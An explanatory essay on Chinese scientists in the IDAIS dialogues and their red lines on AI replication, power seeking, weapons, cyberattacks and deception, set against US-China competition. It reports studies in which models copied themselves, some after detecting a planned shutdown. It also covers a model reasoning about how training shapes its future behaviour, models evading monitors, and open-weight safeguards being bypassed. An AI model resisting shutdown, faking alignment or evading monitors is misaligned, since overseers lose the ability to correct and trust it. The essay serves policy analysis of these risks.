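# Chinese AI scientists on US-China cooperation on AI safety

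## Who the scientists are and what they dispute

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI and sign public statements about them. Four computer scientists, two of them professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started the series in October 2023. The meetings cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The United States and China lead in building frontier AI. Policy makers in both countries disagree about whether it matters for safety if an American or a Chinese developer reaches the most powerful AI first, and the IDAIS statements bear on that question.

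People who make the race argument hold that AI will be safer if a particular country, usually the United States, stays ahead, because the leader has time to be careful and can stop a hostile government from using the technology to coerce others. In July 2026, American AI companies were still stressing the risks of China's rise, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

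The scientists who sign the IDAIS statements start from a different danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Such a system would endanger everyone, wherever its makers live. The philosopher Brian Wong argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) that the two countries have a strong self-interested reason to cooperate on safety even while they compete, since a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could threaten humanity as a whole.

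These positions are partly about different dangers. If the main danger is what a government would do with an obedient AI system, it matters a great deal which government controls it. If the danger is that the system may obey nobody, nationality matters only to the extent that one country's developers are more careful than the other's. The signatories of the first IDAIS statement believed in both dangers.

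### Five Chinese signatories

Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the Chinese participants, is one of the most outspoken Chinese scientists on the dangers of AI and has also trained many of the people who build it. Born in China and trained at Harvard, he is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, which The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions* (2022) likens to a Nobel Prize for computer science. At Tsinghua he runs the institute that houses the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme whose graduates staff and found many Chinese AI firms. His former students started the software company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai, according to TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024), and since 2018 he has set up four AI institutes. In 2024 he became head of Tsinghua's new College of AI, and President Xi Jinping praised his work in a public letter. In July 2026 he chaired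 the academic meeting of the World AI Conference, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI* (2026) described as a way to strengthen China's presence in AI research.

Zhang Ya-Qin, also a computer scientist, was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He does not oppose fast development. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), Zhang (2024) called AI the engine of a fourth industrial revolution and listed agents that write code and upgrade themselves among its main directions. Three months earlier he had signed the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted to prohibit systems that improve themselves autonomously. The two views are compatible, though only narrowly, if a person approves each improvement.

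Zeng Yi, the third computer scientist, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and ethics. He has held the most international posts of the group, including a seat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and he warned the Security Council about possible human extinction. In China, he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and he directs a municipal safety institute in Beijing. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, set out a path from preventing risk, which he calls passive, to actively seeking symbiosis with machines, a framing few of his Western co-signatories would use.

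Xue Lan is a policy scholar who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including one that AI should always remain under human control. He also led the drafting of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits all countries but that no country will fully supply alone. In public, he tends to link safety to development. In July 2024, he called for more dialogue between governments on AI safety and cited an analysis that found AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's development goals (Xinmin Evening News, *以善治促善智* ["Good Governance for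 Good Intelligence"], 2024).

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center has held unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense (Brookings, 2025). Fu led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. Her signature carries no technical authority, but she knows what a Chinese official can accept.

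Singer and colleagues point out that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Foreign governments take an interest in the group because of this access. When a Tsinghua professor signs a warning about extinction and keeps his posts, that suggests the party tolerates the message, but it does not show that the leadership shares the fear. In 2025, several of these scholars launched CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues judge that the government probably backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

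### What Yao has said about the danger

Yao has gone further in his own speeches than in the texts he signs. Singer and colleagues quote a recording of his July 2024 speech to a largely domestic audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said people had suddenly learned how to make "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and asked whether they could be sure of living with it. He warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and said he expected a lot of destruction, whether from the nature of the computer or from malicious actors. At the same conference he also spoke about the rewards, saying that if AI made everyone ten times as productive, the world's output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports this remark alongside his complaint about data security.

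A year later, Yao gave a reason from his own field. In an interview in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that AGI was arriving faster than people had anticipated and that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees. Theorists like Yao can often prove that a conventional algorithm gives the right answer on every input, but nobody can prove this for a large neural network, which gets its behaviour from training on data and which its makers can only test on samples.

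That is a good reason for caution, but the word "eliminated" also requires the premise that a more capable system would act against the people who run it. The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, held the same week as the interview, dealt with evidence for that premise. In the statement IDAIS published, Yao and the other signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By then Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves reported models that deceived people to reach an objective or feigned agreement with human values. Singer and colleagues reviewed those reports in June 2025 and called the evidence for catastrophic risk inconclusive but growing, which seems a fair description of the evidence Yao had.

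### How a dialogue works

IDAIS is an unofficial, or "track 2", dialogue between experts who do not formally represent their governments. Siddiqui et al. (2025) classify it this way and see it as a complement to official steps such as the declaration both countries signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The label fits only loosely, because some signatories have government ties. Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai statement, directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry, and a senior official of Singapore's communications authority signed in Venice.

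Each meeting lasts two to four days. The Safe AI Forum, led by Fynn Heide, runs the series and finds a partner for each meeting. Its partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, an Oxford University governance group in London, and two local institutes in Shanghai, one of which has Yao as its dean. Participants write the statement at the meeting. In London, the scientists and governance experts drafted and signed theirs over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants sign as individuals, with their posts beside their names, and the organisers publish the text in English and Chinese. Some signatories come from AI companies. The founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

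The participants then present their statement to influential people. In Beijing they discussed and agreed a statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything. In Shanghai the participants again met officials and technology executives. The Venice audience was a group of policy makers and experts that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

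- **Oxford, October 2023:** a general call for coordinated action and regulation.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** red lines, things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whoever builds it.
- **Venice, September 2024:** AI safety as a global public good.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** deception by AI systems, and human control over them.
- **London, April 2026:** cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI makes easier.

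Ryan Hass said on a Brookings podcast (2026) that he had met scepticism about track 2 talks both while he worked in government and since he left it. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns of a risk particular to this subject, that experts who explain a danger in detail may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or disclose what their own side can do. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), however, credits the Brookings-Tsinghua talks with exploring new issues before either government has settled its position, and attributes their survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Those who argue for the talks are often the people who run them. Heide himself co-wrote a guide for organisers that calls such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023, in *International AI safety dialogues*).

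Official talks are separate from the scientists' discussions. During Donald Trump's visit to China in 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume government dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua University's security centre noted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that a dialogue had begun.

### The Oxford statement of 2023

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its four conveners were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety group, organised it with Russell's research centre, CHAI, and the Ditchley Foundation (FAR.AI Staff, 2023, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*). The organisers released the statement at the end of the month, just before governments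 met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Some press accounts have confused the two events and placed the scientists at Bletchley.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text and the names of the nineteen signatories. Only four held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. Xue and Fu first signed in Beijing the following spring, so the founding text's Chinese signatories were all technical people.

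The signatories asked governments to require the following:

- registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives;
- independent third-party audits of frontier developers, covering both information security and the safety of the models;
- disclosure to the authorities of developers' risk assessments and of their predictions about how their systems will behave;
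- immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, together with all its copies.

Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that the system will not cross those lines. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

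The English and Chinese versions differ in places. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades"; the Chinese verb is closer to "will pose". Chinese readers thus got the stronger claim about existential risk, which counts against the suspicion that Chinese signatories express alarm only to foreigners. The English version also uses "global public good" for AI safety, an economist's term with consequences for who should pay, while the Chinese version refers more vaguely to the world's common interest.

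The text addresses the race in only one clause, on the responsibility of governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, "to rein in reckless competition". Its list of dangers includes terrorists who misuse AI and systems that escape human control, which threaten both Washington and Beijing. But the signatories added that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. The race argument has some force here, because an obedient system serves whoever owns it.

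Most of the requests are for domestic law. The United States or China could adopt registration and audits without trusting the other, although a rule in one country does little about a dangerous model from the other. Shutdown is harder because a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. The IDAIS participants acknowledged this in their 2026 London text, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in both languages. They describe frontier open-weight releases as "irreversible" and ask for testing beforehand. Many of the leading open models come from China, as the newsletter AI Safety in China observed in 2025, so a strict shutdown rule would heavily burden the industry that Yao's students helped to build. The rule is also incomplete, because the Oxford signatories asked governments to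 define red lines but did not propose any.

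## Beijing 2024: the red lines and how they have held up

The scientists met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and wrote five red lines themselves. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them, and the signatories said they would add to the list at later meetings.

- Replication or improvement: a system must never be able to duplicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts, as does making an exact copy.
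- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

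The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a model able to copy itself would break the replication line even if it never did so. The power-seeking line prohibits actions, and the weapons line limits how much a model can help people develop weapons. The other four lines depend on the deception line, because tests for them are unreliable if a model can hide its abilities from the tester.

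Each line applies to any AI system, including those from countries considered careful. Neither the United States nor China appears in the text. The signatories came closest to geopolitics when they recalled the Cold War, in which scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The comparison suits a document by citizens of rival powers, although nobody can count the abilities inside a neural network the way arms inspectors could count missiles. Someone who makes the race argument could accept all five lines and still object that a rule applying equally to every country holds back whichever one obeys it.

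### The enforcement plan

Governments would do most of the work. The signatories wanted every country to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, though they gave no figures. The Oxford text had called for registering only models. Registering training runs as well would let a government learn of a dangerous system while its developer was still building it, and act before copies spread.

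National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would check each country's rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for their AI. This would give governments a selfish reason to comply, but only if other governments were willing to shut their markets. The United States and China have the largest AI industries and large home markets, so they could best withstand losing that access. A ban on sales also does little about a model whose weights anyone can download for free.

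Developers would have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. Yao has said that AI lacks theoretical guarantees, which leaves tests as the main option for now. The Venice signatories made the same demand of developers six months later, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The signatories also repeated the Oxford request that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, though some of them asked for less when they spoke for themselves. That same month Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting, called for at least 10 or 15 per cent, according to AI Safety in China. He pointed out that makers of nuclear plant equipment devote 95 per cent of their research spending to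 safety. Zhang Ya-Qin's proposal was also below a third.

### Who signed, and what it bound them to

Thirteen of the twenty-four signatories were from China, compared with four of the nineteen at Oxford. Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based Turing Award winner whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, signed for the first time. The business signatories were all Chinese and included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta signed. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but did not sign.

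AI Safety in China called the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither man had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. The newsletter also warned that the text has no binding requirements, so neither man's company had committed to any concrete safety measure. Zhang endorsed the view that no system, including his own company's, should have certain abilities, and that developers should have to prove their systems lack them. His signature gave nobody the right to inspect Zhipu's models, and Zhipu faced no penalty for building one that crossed a line.

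Chinese companies have since made vaguer promises in their own names. Seventeen had signed voluntary safety commitments by the end of 2024, and five more joined in July 2025, according to the *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference by Concordia AI, which publishes *AI Safety in China*. The companies promise to maintain safety teams, test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields", without defining those risks. Their published accounts of how they keep these promises are mostly generic.

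### Supervised research and the word "approval"

Suppose a developer gives an AI system a month's computing budget to make the company's next model better at programming. The system chooses the experiments, writes the training code and produces a stronger model. An engineer reads weekly summaries, can stop the work at any time and approves the result. Under the Beijing wording, has the system improved itself without explicit human approval and assistance?

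A lenient regulator would say the system did not cross the red line. The stronger model counts as an improvement, because the signatories included new systems of greater ability, but a person agreed to the project and accepted the result. A strict regulator would answer that the engineer approved only a goal and some summaries, and never saw most of the changes. The text also requires assistance, and reading summaries hardly counts as assistance. The words "be able to" strengthen the case against the developer, because if the system could have done the same month's work with nobody watching, it already has the forbidden ability, regardless of the engineer's approval.

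The strict reading fits the text better, but it would also forbid any system that can do AI research alone, including the self-upgrading agents that Zhang Ya-Qin expects. The signatories probably did not all intend that.

Companies use still other definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's, which covers the ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability". This definition doesn't depend on human approval, so the supervised system in the example could fall under it and still satisfy the lenient regulator.

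Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, named a clearer point at which AI becomes dangerous. He told the Shanghai conference that July that once AI is in charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what people can forecast or control. An inspector could at least ask who chose the training data and who started the run. To turn the Beijing red line into a usable rule, regulators would have to decide which changes need a person's approval and how much computing power a system may use between approvals.

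### Shanghai 2025: red lines that others can check

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 addresses part of this problem. Its signatories asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to test advanced models and monitor them before and after release, and they wanted more research into systems that are safe by design. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a wider appeal, likewise asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" lines.

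The new lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines cover abilities. Outsiders can agree more easily on whether a system has done something than on whether it can. But the evidence that a system has crossed a line may come only after the harm is done.

Concordia AI observed that earlier IDAIS texts had placed the risks largely in the future, while in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some systems already try to undermine their creators' control and are able to do so. In the Chinese press article *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* ("'AI Godfather' Hinton, Andrew Yao and Other Scientists"), Gu (2025) compared the Beijing lines to the tightening headband that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel, but described the Shanghai text as being about alignment and control.

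In an interview that week with Jin and Qian (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton said he expected countries to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because "all countries want to prevent that". He thought any country that found a method would gladly share it. That is plausible for safety methods, but a government could share them and still conceal a model that crosses a line, which is why the word "verifiable" matters.

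IDAIS lists 32 signatories in Shanghai. They included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, but nobody from two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and ByteDance. Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose experiments had already tested one of the Beijing red lines, also signed. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the meeting, published its own framework with Concordia AI, which set warning levels and red lines for self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory then evaluated 18 models against them.

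### Replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two openly available models in December 2024, one from the American company Meta and one from China's Alibaba. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told each model to copy itself and then left it alone. Neither model ever refused. Meta's produced a working, separate copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine.

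The word "surpassed" in that title is open to dispute, because the researchers had told the systems to copy themselves and an instruction is a form of approval. But they gave no assistance, and the Beijing line requires both approval and assistance. On a literal reading, both models crossed it.

A gap of four trials between two models is not evidence of a difference between their countries. The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), suggests that ability matters more than country. It found that 11 of 32 systems, from model families around the world, could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10 per cent to 70 per cent as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In some runs, a system working on an unrelated task detected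 a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being instructed to.

OpenAI and Google had rated their own flagship models as posing minimal risk of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, researchers had seen abilities relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary forms and only in laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But by May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported systems that could both break into another machine and copy themselves onto it. The paper measures whether a system can replicate, not whether it would try. Anthropic, meanwhile, had removed autonomous replication, which the Beijing signatories had wanted to ban outright, from the list of abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards.

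### Deception and loss of control

No published result shows a model that consistently deceives its developers about the other red lines, and such a result would be hard to obtain. Researchers look for precursors instead. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, described one in a Zhipu model in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its present actions might shape future models through training.

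In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed were its developer's, so it had not crossed the deception line. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training to avoid correction, and pursue those goals after release. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards. OpenAI has reported elaborate reasoning of that kind in its own models, and its researchers sometimes struggled to tell whether a model believed it was being tested. A Chinese and an American developer therefore face related problems, probably because they train their models in similar ways.

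A broader comparison comes from two institutes that Yao heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested thirteen models, ten Chinese and three American. They gave each model a score for misaligned motives (power seeking is one), another for harmful capabilities and a third for evading monitors, and multiplied the three:

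loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the factors are multiplied, a model with a very low score on any one of them has a low total, however capable it is. The team then ran 400 simulated cases, counting a model as having failed if it completed a harmful task and the monitor missed it. Across the thirteen models, the scores correlated strongly with the failure rates, at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

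OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to monitor evasion. Nationality cannot explain a gap between two American models. Scores also varied within Alibaba's Qwen family, and rose when the researchers switched on a model's reasoning mode. However, three American models are too few to rank the two countries, and the team designed its scenarios to elicit misconduct, so the failure rates do not predict everyday behaviour. Such tests also cannot show what a government would do with a model that obeys it, the danger that most concerns people who make the race argument.

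### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest on the cyber line, where American models are ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, under the right conditions, find and exploit previously unknown security flaws without human supervision. In OpenAI's test on 20 serious vulnerabilities, Astra beat the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two new flaws. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish, the second model to do so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI built the Astra test itself, but a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided probably has the ability that the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid.

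GLM-5.3 is weaker but still capable. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59 per cent on one set of attack scenarios. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts scenarios completed at least once and the second is an average success rate.

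The companies differ more clearly in how they release their models. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra because of hacking concerns, according to Fortune. Zhipu planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after launch, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the cybersecurity risk. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, once the weights were out, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude, but the testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu.

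The Beijing signatories did not specify whether "AI system" means only the trained model or also the safeguards around it, and which company is closer to the line depends on the definition. If the term covers only the model, OpenAI's models are further over the line. If it includes the safeguards, a well-guarded American system may stay within the line while a less capable Chinese one does not, because anyone can bypass the Chinese system's safeguards. American companies also release models openly, and one of the two models that copied themselves in the first Fudan study came from Meta.

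How Anthropic used its lead gives the race argument some support. The company gave its own strong hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But when Fasano and colleagues were writing, only five months after Anthropic announced that model, anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

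## Venice 2024: separating safety from competition

Six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists met in Venice to work out how governments could enforce the red lines. They set out their plan in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), and their central request was that states treat AI safety as a field of academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities".

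The signatories took the US-China rivalry over capabilities as given and asked that safety be exempt from it. A government can accept that more easily than a pause, and so can someone who makes the race argument, because the United States could share a method of testing models with China and still lead. Both countries would also gain. If an American laboratory learned how to stop models from deceiving their testers, Chinese developers' use of the method would make Americans safer too.

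### Can the two be kept apart?

Some safety research makes models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer. The technique later helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT, so a rival who learned it as safety research also gained a commercial asset.

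Testing leaks information in another way. To find out whether a model can run a cyberattack, a developer has to build hard hacking exercises and record how far the model gets. A rival can learn from the results how strong the model is, and the exercises can also be used to train a model to hack better. Governments also use tests for political advantage. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof of American dominance.

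Other work, such as a common format for incident reports or rules on how auditors handle confidential data, is much easier to share because it does not make any model more capable. Safety can probably be kept separate from competition in procedures and in verification, which lets one party check another's safety claims without relying on trust. The separation is weakest for methods that shape how a model behaves, and these methods may matter most for preventing loss of control.

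The signatories' long-term aim makes it even harder to separate safety from competition. They want states eventually to build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. Such a regime would limit capabilities, which are what the two countries are competing over. A government that joined to share testing methods would at some point be asked not to build certain models.

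### One model's path through the system

The plan has three parts: agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework for safety assurance, and funds for research on safety and verification. Suppose China and the United States have both adopted the plan, and a company in Shanghai wants to train a large model called Heron.

The company first registers Heron with China's AI safety authority. An international body brings that authority together with its counterparts abroad and makes sure each country applies a minimum set of measures. These include registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance.

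During training, the company regularly tests Heron for dangerous abilities. The signatories want early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below all the thresholds needs only limited testing. Heron crosses the hacking threshold because it can break into a small, weakly defended test network.

The company must now submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. The signatories ask for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, like those engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover the company's incentives and who is accountable for safety. Independent auditors then check the company's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. The state could also forbid further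 training or release until outside experts approve the case.

This is demanding. Suppose the company claims that Heron's safeguards fail against fewer than 1 in 10,000 malicious requests. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so the company needs about 30,000 attempts without a safeguard failure. Even then, a million malicious requests could produce up to a hundred successes. The calculation also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers and that Heron behaves the same way when it is not being tested. The Venice signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, but nobody yet has a better basis for the numbers they want.

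Once Heron is on sale, the company monitors its behaviour, and an automatic check shuts the model down if someone runs it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case. If a criminal gang still uses Heron to disable a hospital's network, the company reports the incident, the Chinese authority warns its counterparts, and they follow a contingency plan.

The plan has at least two gaps. In their summary, the signatories require a safety case before a company deploys a model, but a developer could use the model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before selling it. In the detailed text, they say only that states "could" require approval before further training. The signatories also do not mention open-weight models, whose copies a developer cannot monitor or shut down.

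### Checking a rival's promises

Officials in Washington would still have to decide whether to believe what Beijing told them about Heron. Critics of such agreements object that the officials could not know whether it was true. The company might register Heron and secretly train a stronger model, perhaps with the authority's help, and a country that kept its promises would fall behind.

The Venice signatories replied by pointing to past arms control, in which "globally trusted verification methods have allowed, and could allow again" specific agreements between states. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they agreed to destroy a whole class of weapons because each could inspect the other's bases. For thirteen years, each also kept a permanent team of inspectors at the gates of one of the other's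 missile plants. Because the Venice proposals include a way to check compliance, they are closer to these later arms control treaties than to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, with which Noema compares Venice.

The precedent shows that enemies can verify an agreement, though AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A model's weights fit on a few disks and are easy to copy and move, unlike a missile. Inspectors would probably have to start with the chips, which are easier to count. A big training run needs many thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of power.

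The signatories named three methods of verification, and each exists today in some form.

Audits are the most advanced form of verification. Government institutes and private firms already test frontier models, sometimes before release, but they usually need the developer's consent, and no auditor has authority in both countries. Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities easier to verify, because anyone can then test it without the developer's consent. Anthropic's staff, for example, examined GLM-5.3 without needing Zhipu's permission.

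With software records, a developer could save a digital fingerprint of the model at intervals during training. An auditor could later rerun a short stretch and check whether the result matches the saved fingerprint. This would expose a false account of the training without making the model's weights public. Researchers have tried versions of this method on small models. This method cannot reveal a training run that the developer never recorded.

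The third method uses the chips themselves. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips can already produce a signed report on the software they are running. Nvidia designed this to protect customers from whoever hosts their data. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated such protections, and a government that owns the building would have the same access. The method also faces a political obstacle, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had since ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build their own. A mechanism in American chips would therefore miss many of the systems that Washington most wants to check.

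Inspectors could therefore check much about a model that a developer showed them, but could not yet rule out that the developer was hiding another. The signatories knew the methods were immature, so they asked for global funds to develop them. They wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, a vaguer target than the one-third requested at Oxford and Beijing.

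### National authorities and China's institute

The Venice participants included Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement. *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), published by his own institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists him among the conveners and reports that "the scientists" signed, but one archived list of signatories omits him. He certainly supported the process, and said in the organisers' announcement that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements in writing policy. He gave no example, and as a convener he had a reason to think well of the meetings.

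Governments have since adopted parts of the plan, mostly through domestic rules. The European Union requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Since 2023, China has required public chatbot services to register, mainly so that regulators can control what the chatbots produce.

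The system depends on national authorities that can demand information and stop a release. CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes, is not such an authority. When Singer and colleagues studied it that year, its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British institute, it did not test frontier models, although some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have the skills to do so. In the Heron example, CnAISDA could send someone to the international body, but another Chinese agency would have to inspect the company.

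Still, a foreign institute that wants to compare testing methods needs a contact in China, and CnAISDA's scholars already know many of the Western scientists. The network is more useful for the cooperation the Venice signatories wanted than for enforcement.

### London 2026: a threat from outside both governments

In their London statement of April 2026, the scientists turned to criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups that could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Their request for testing before open-weight releases fills the gap in the Venice text, though it would burden China's developers most.

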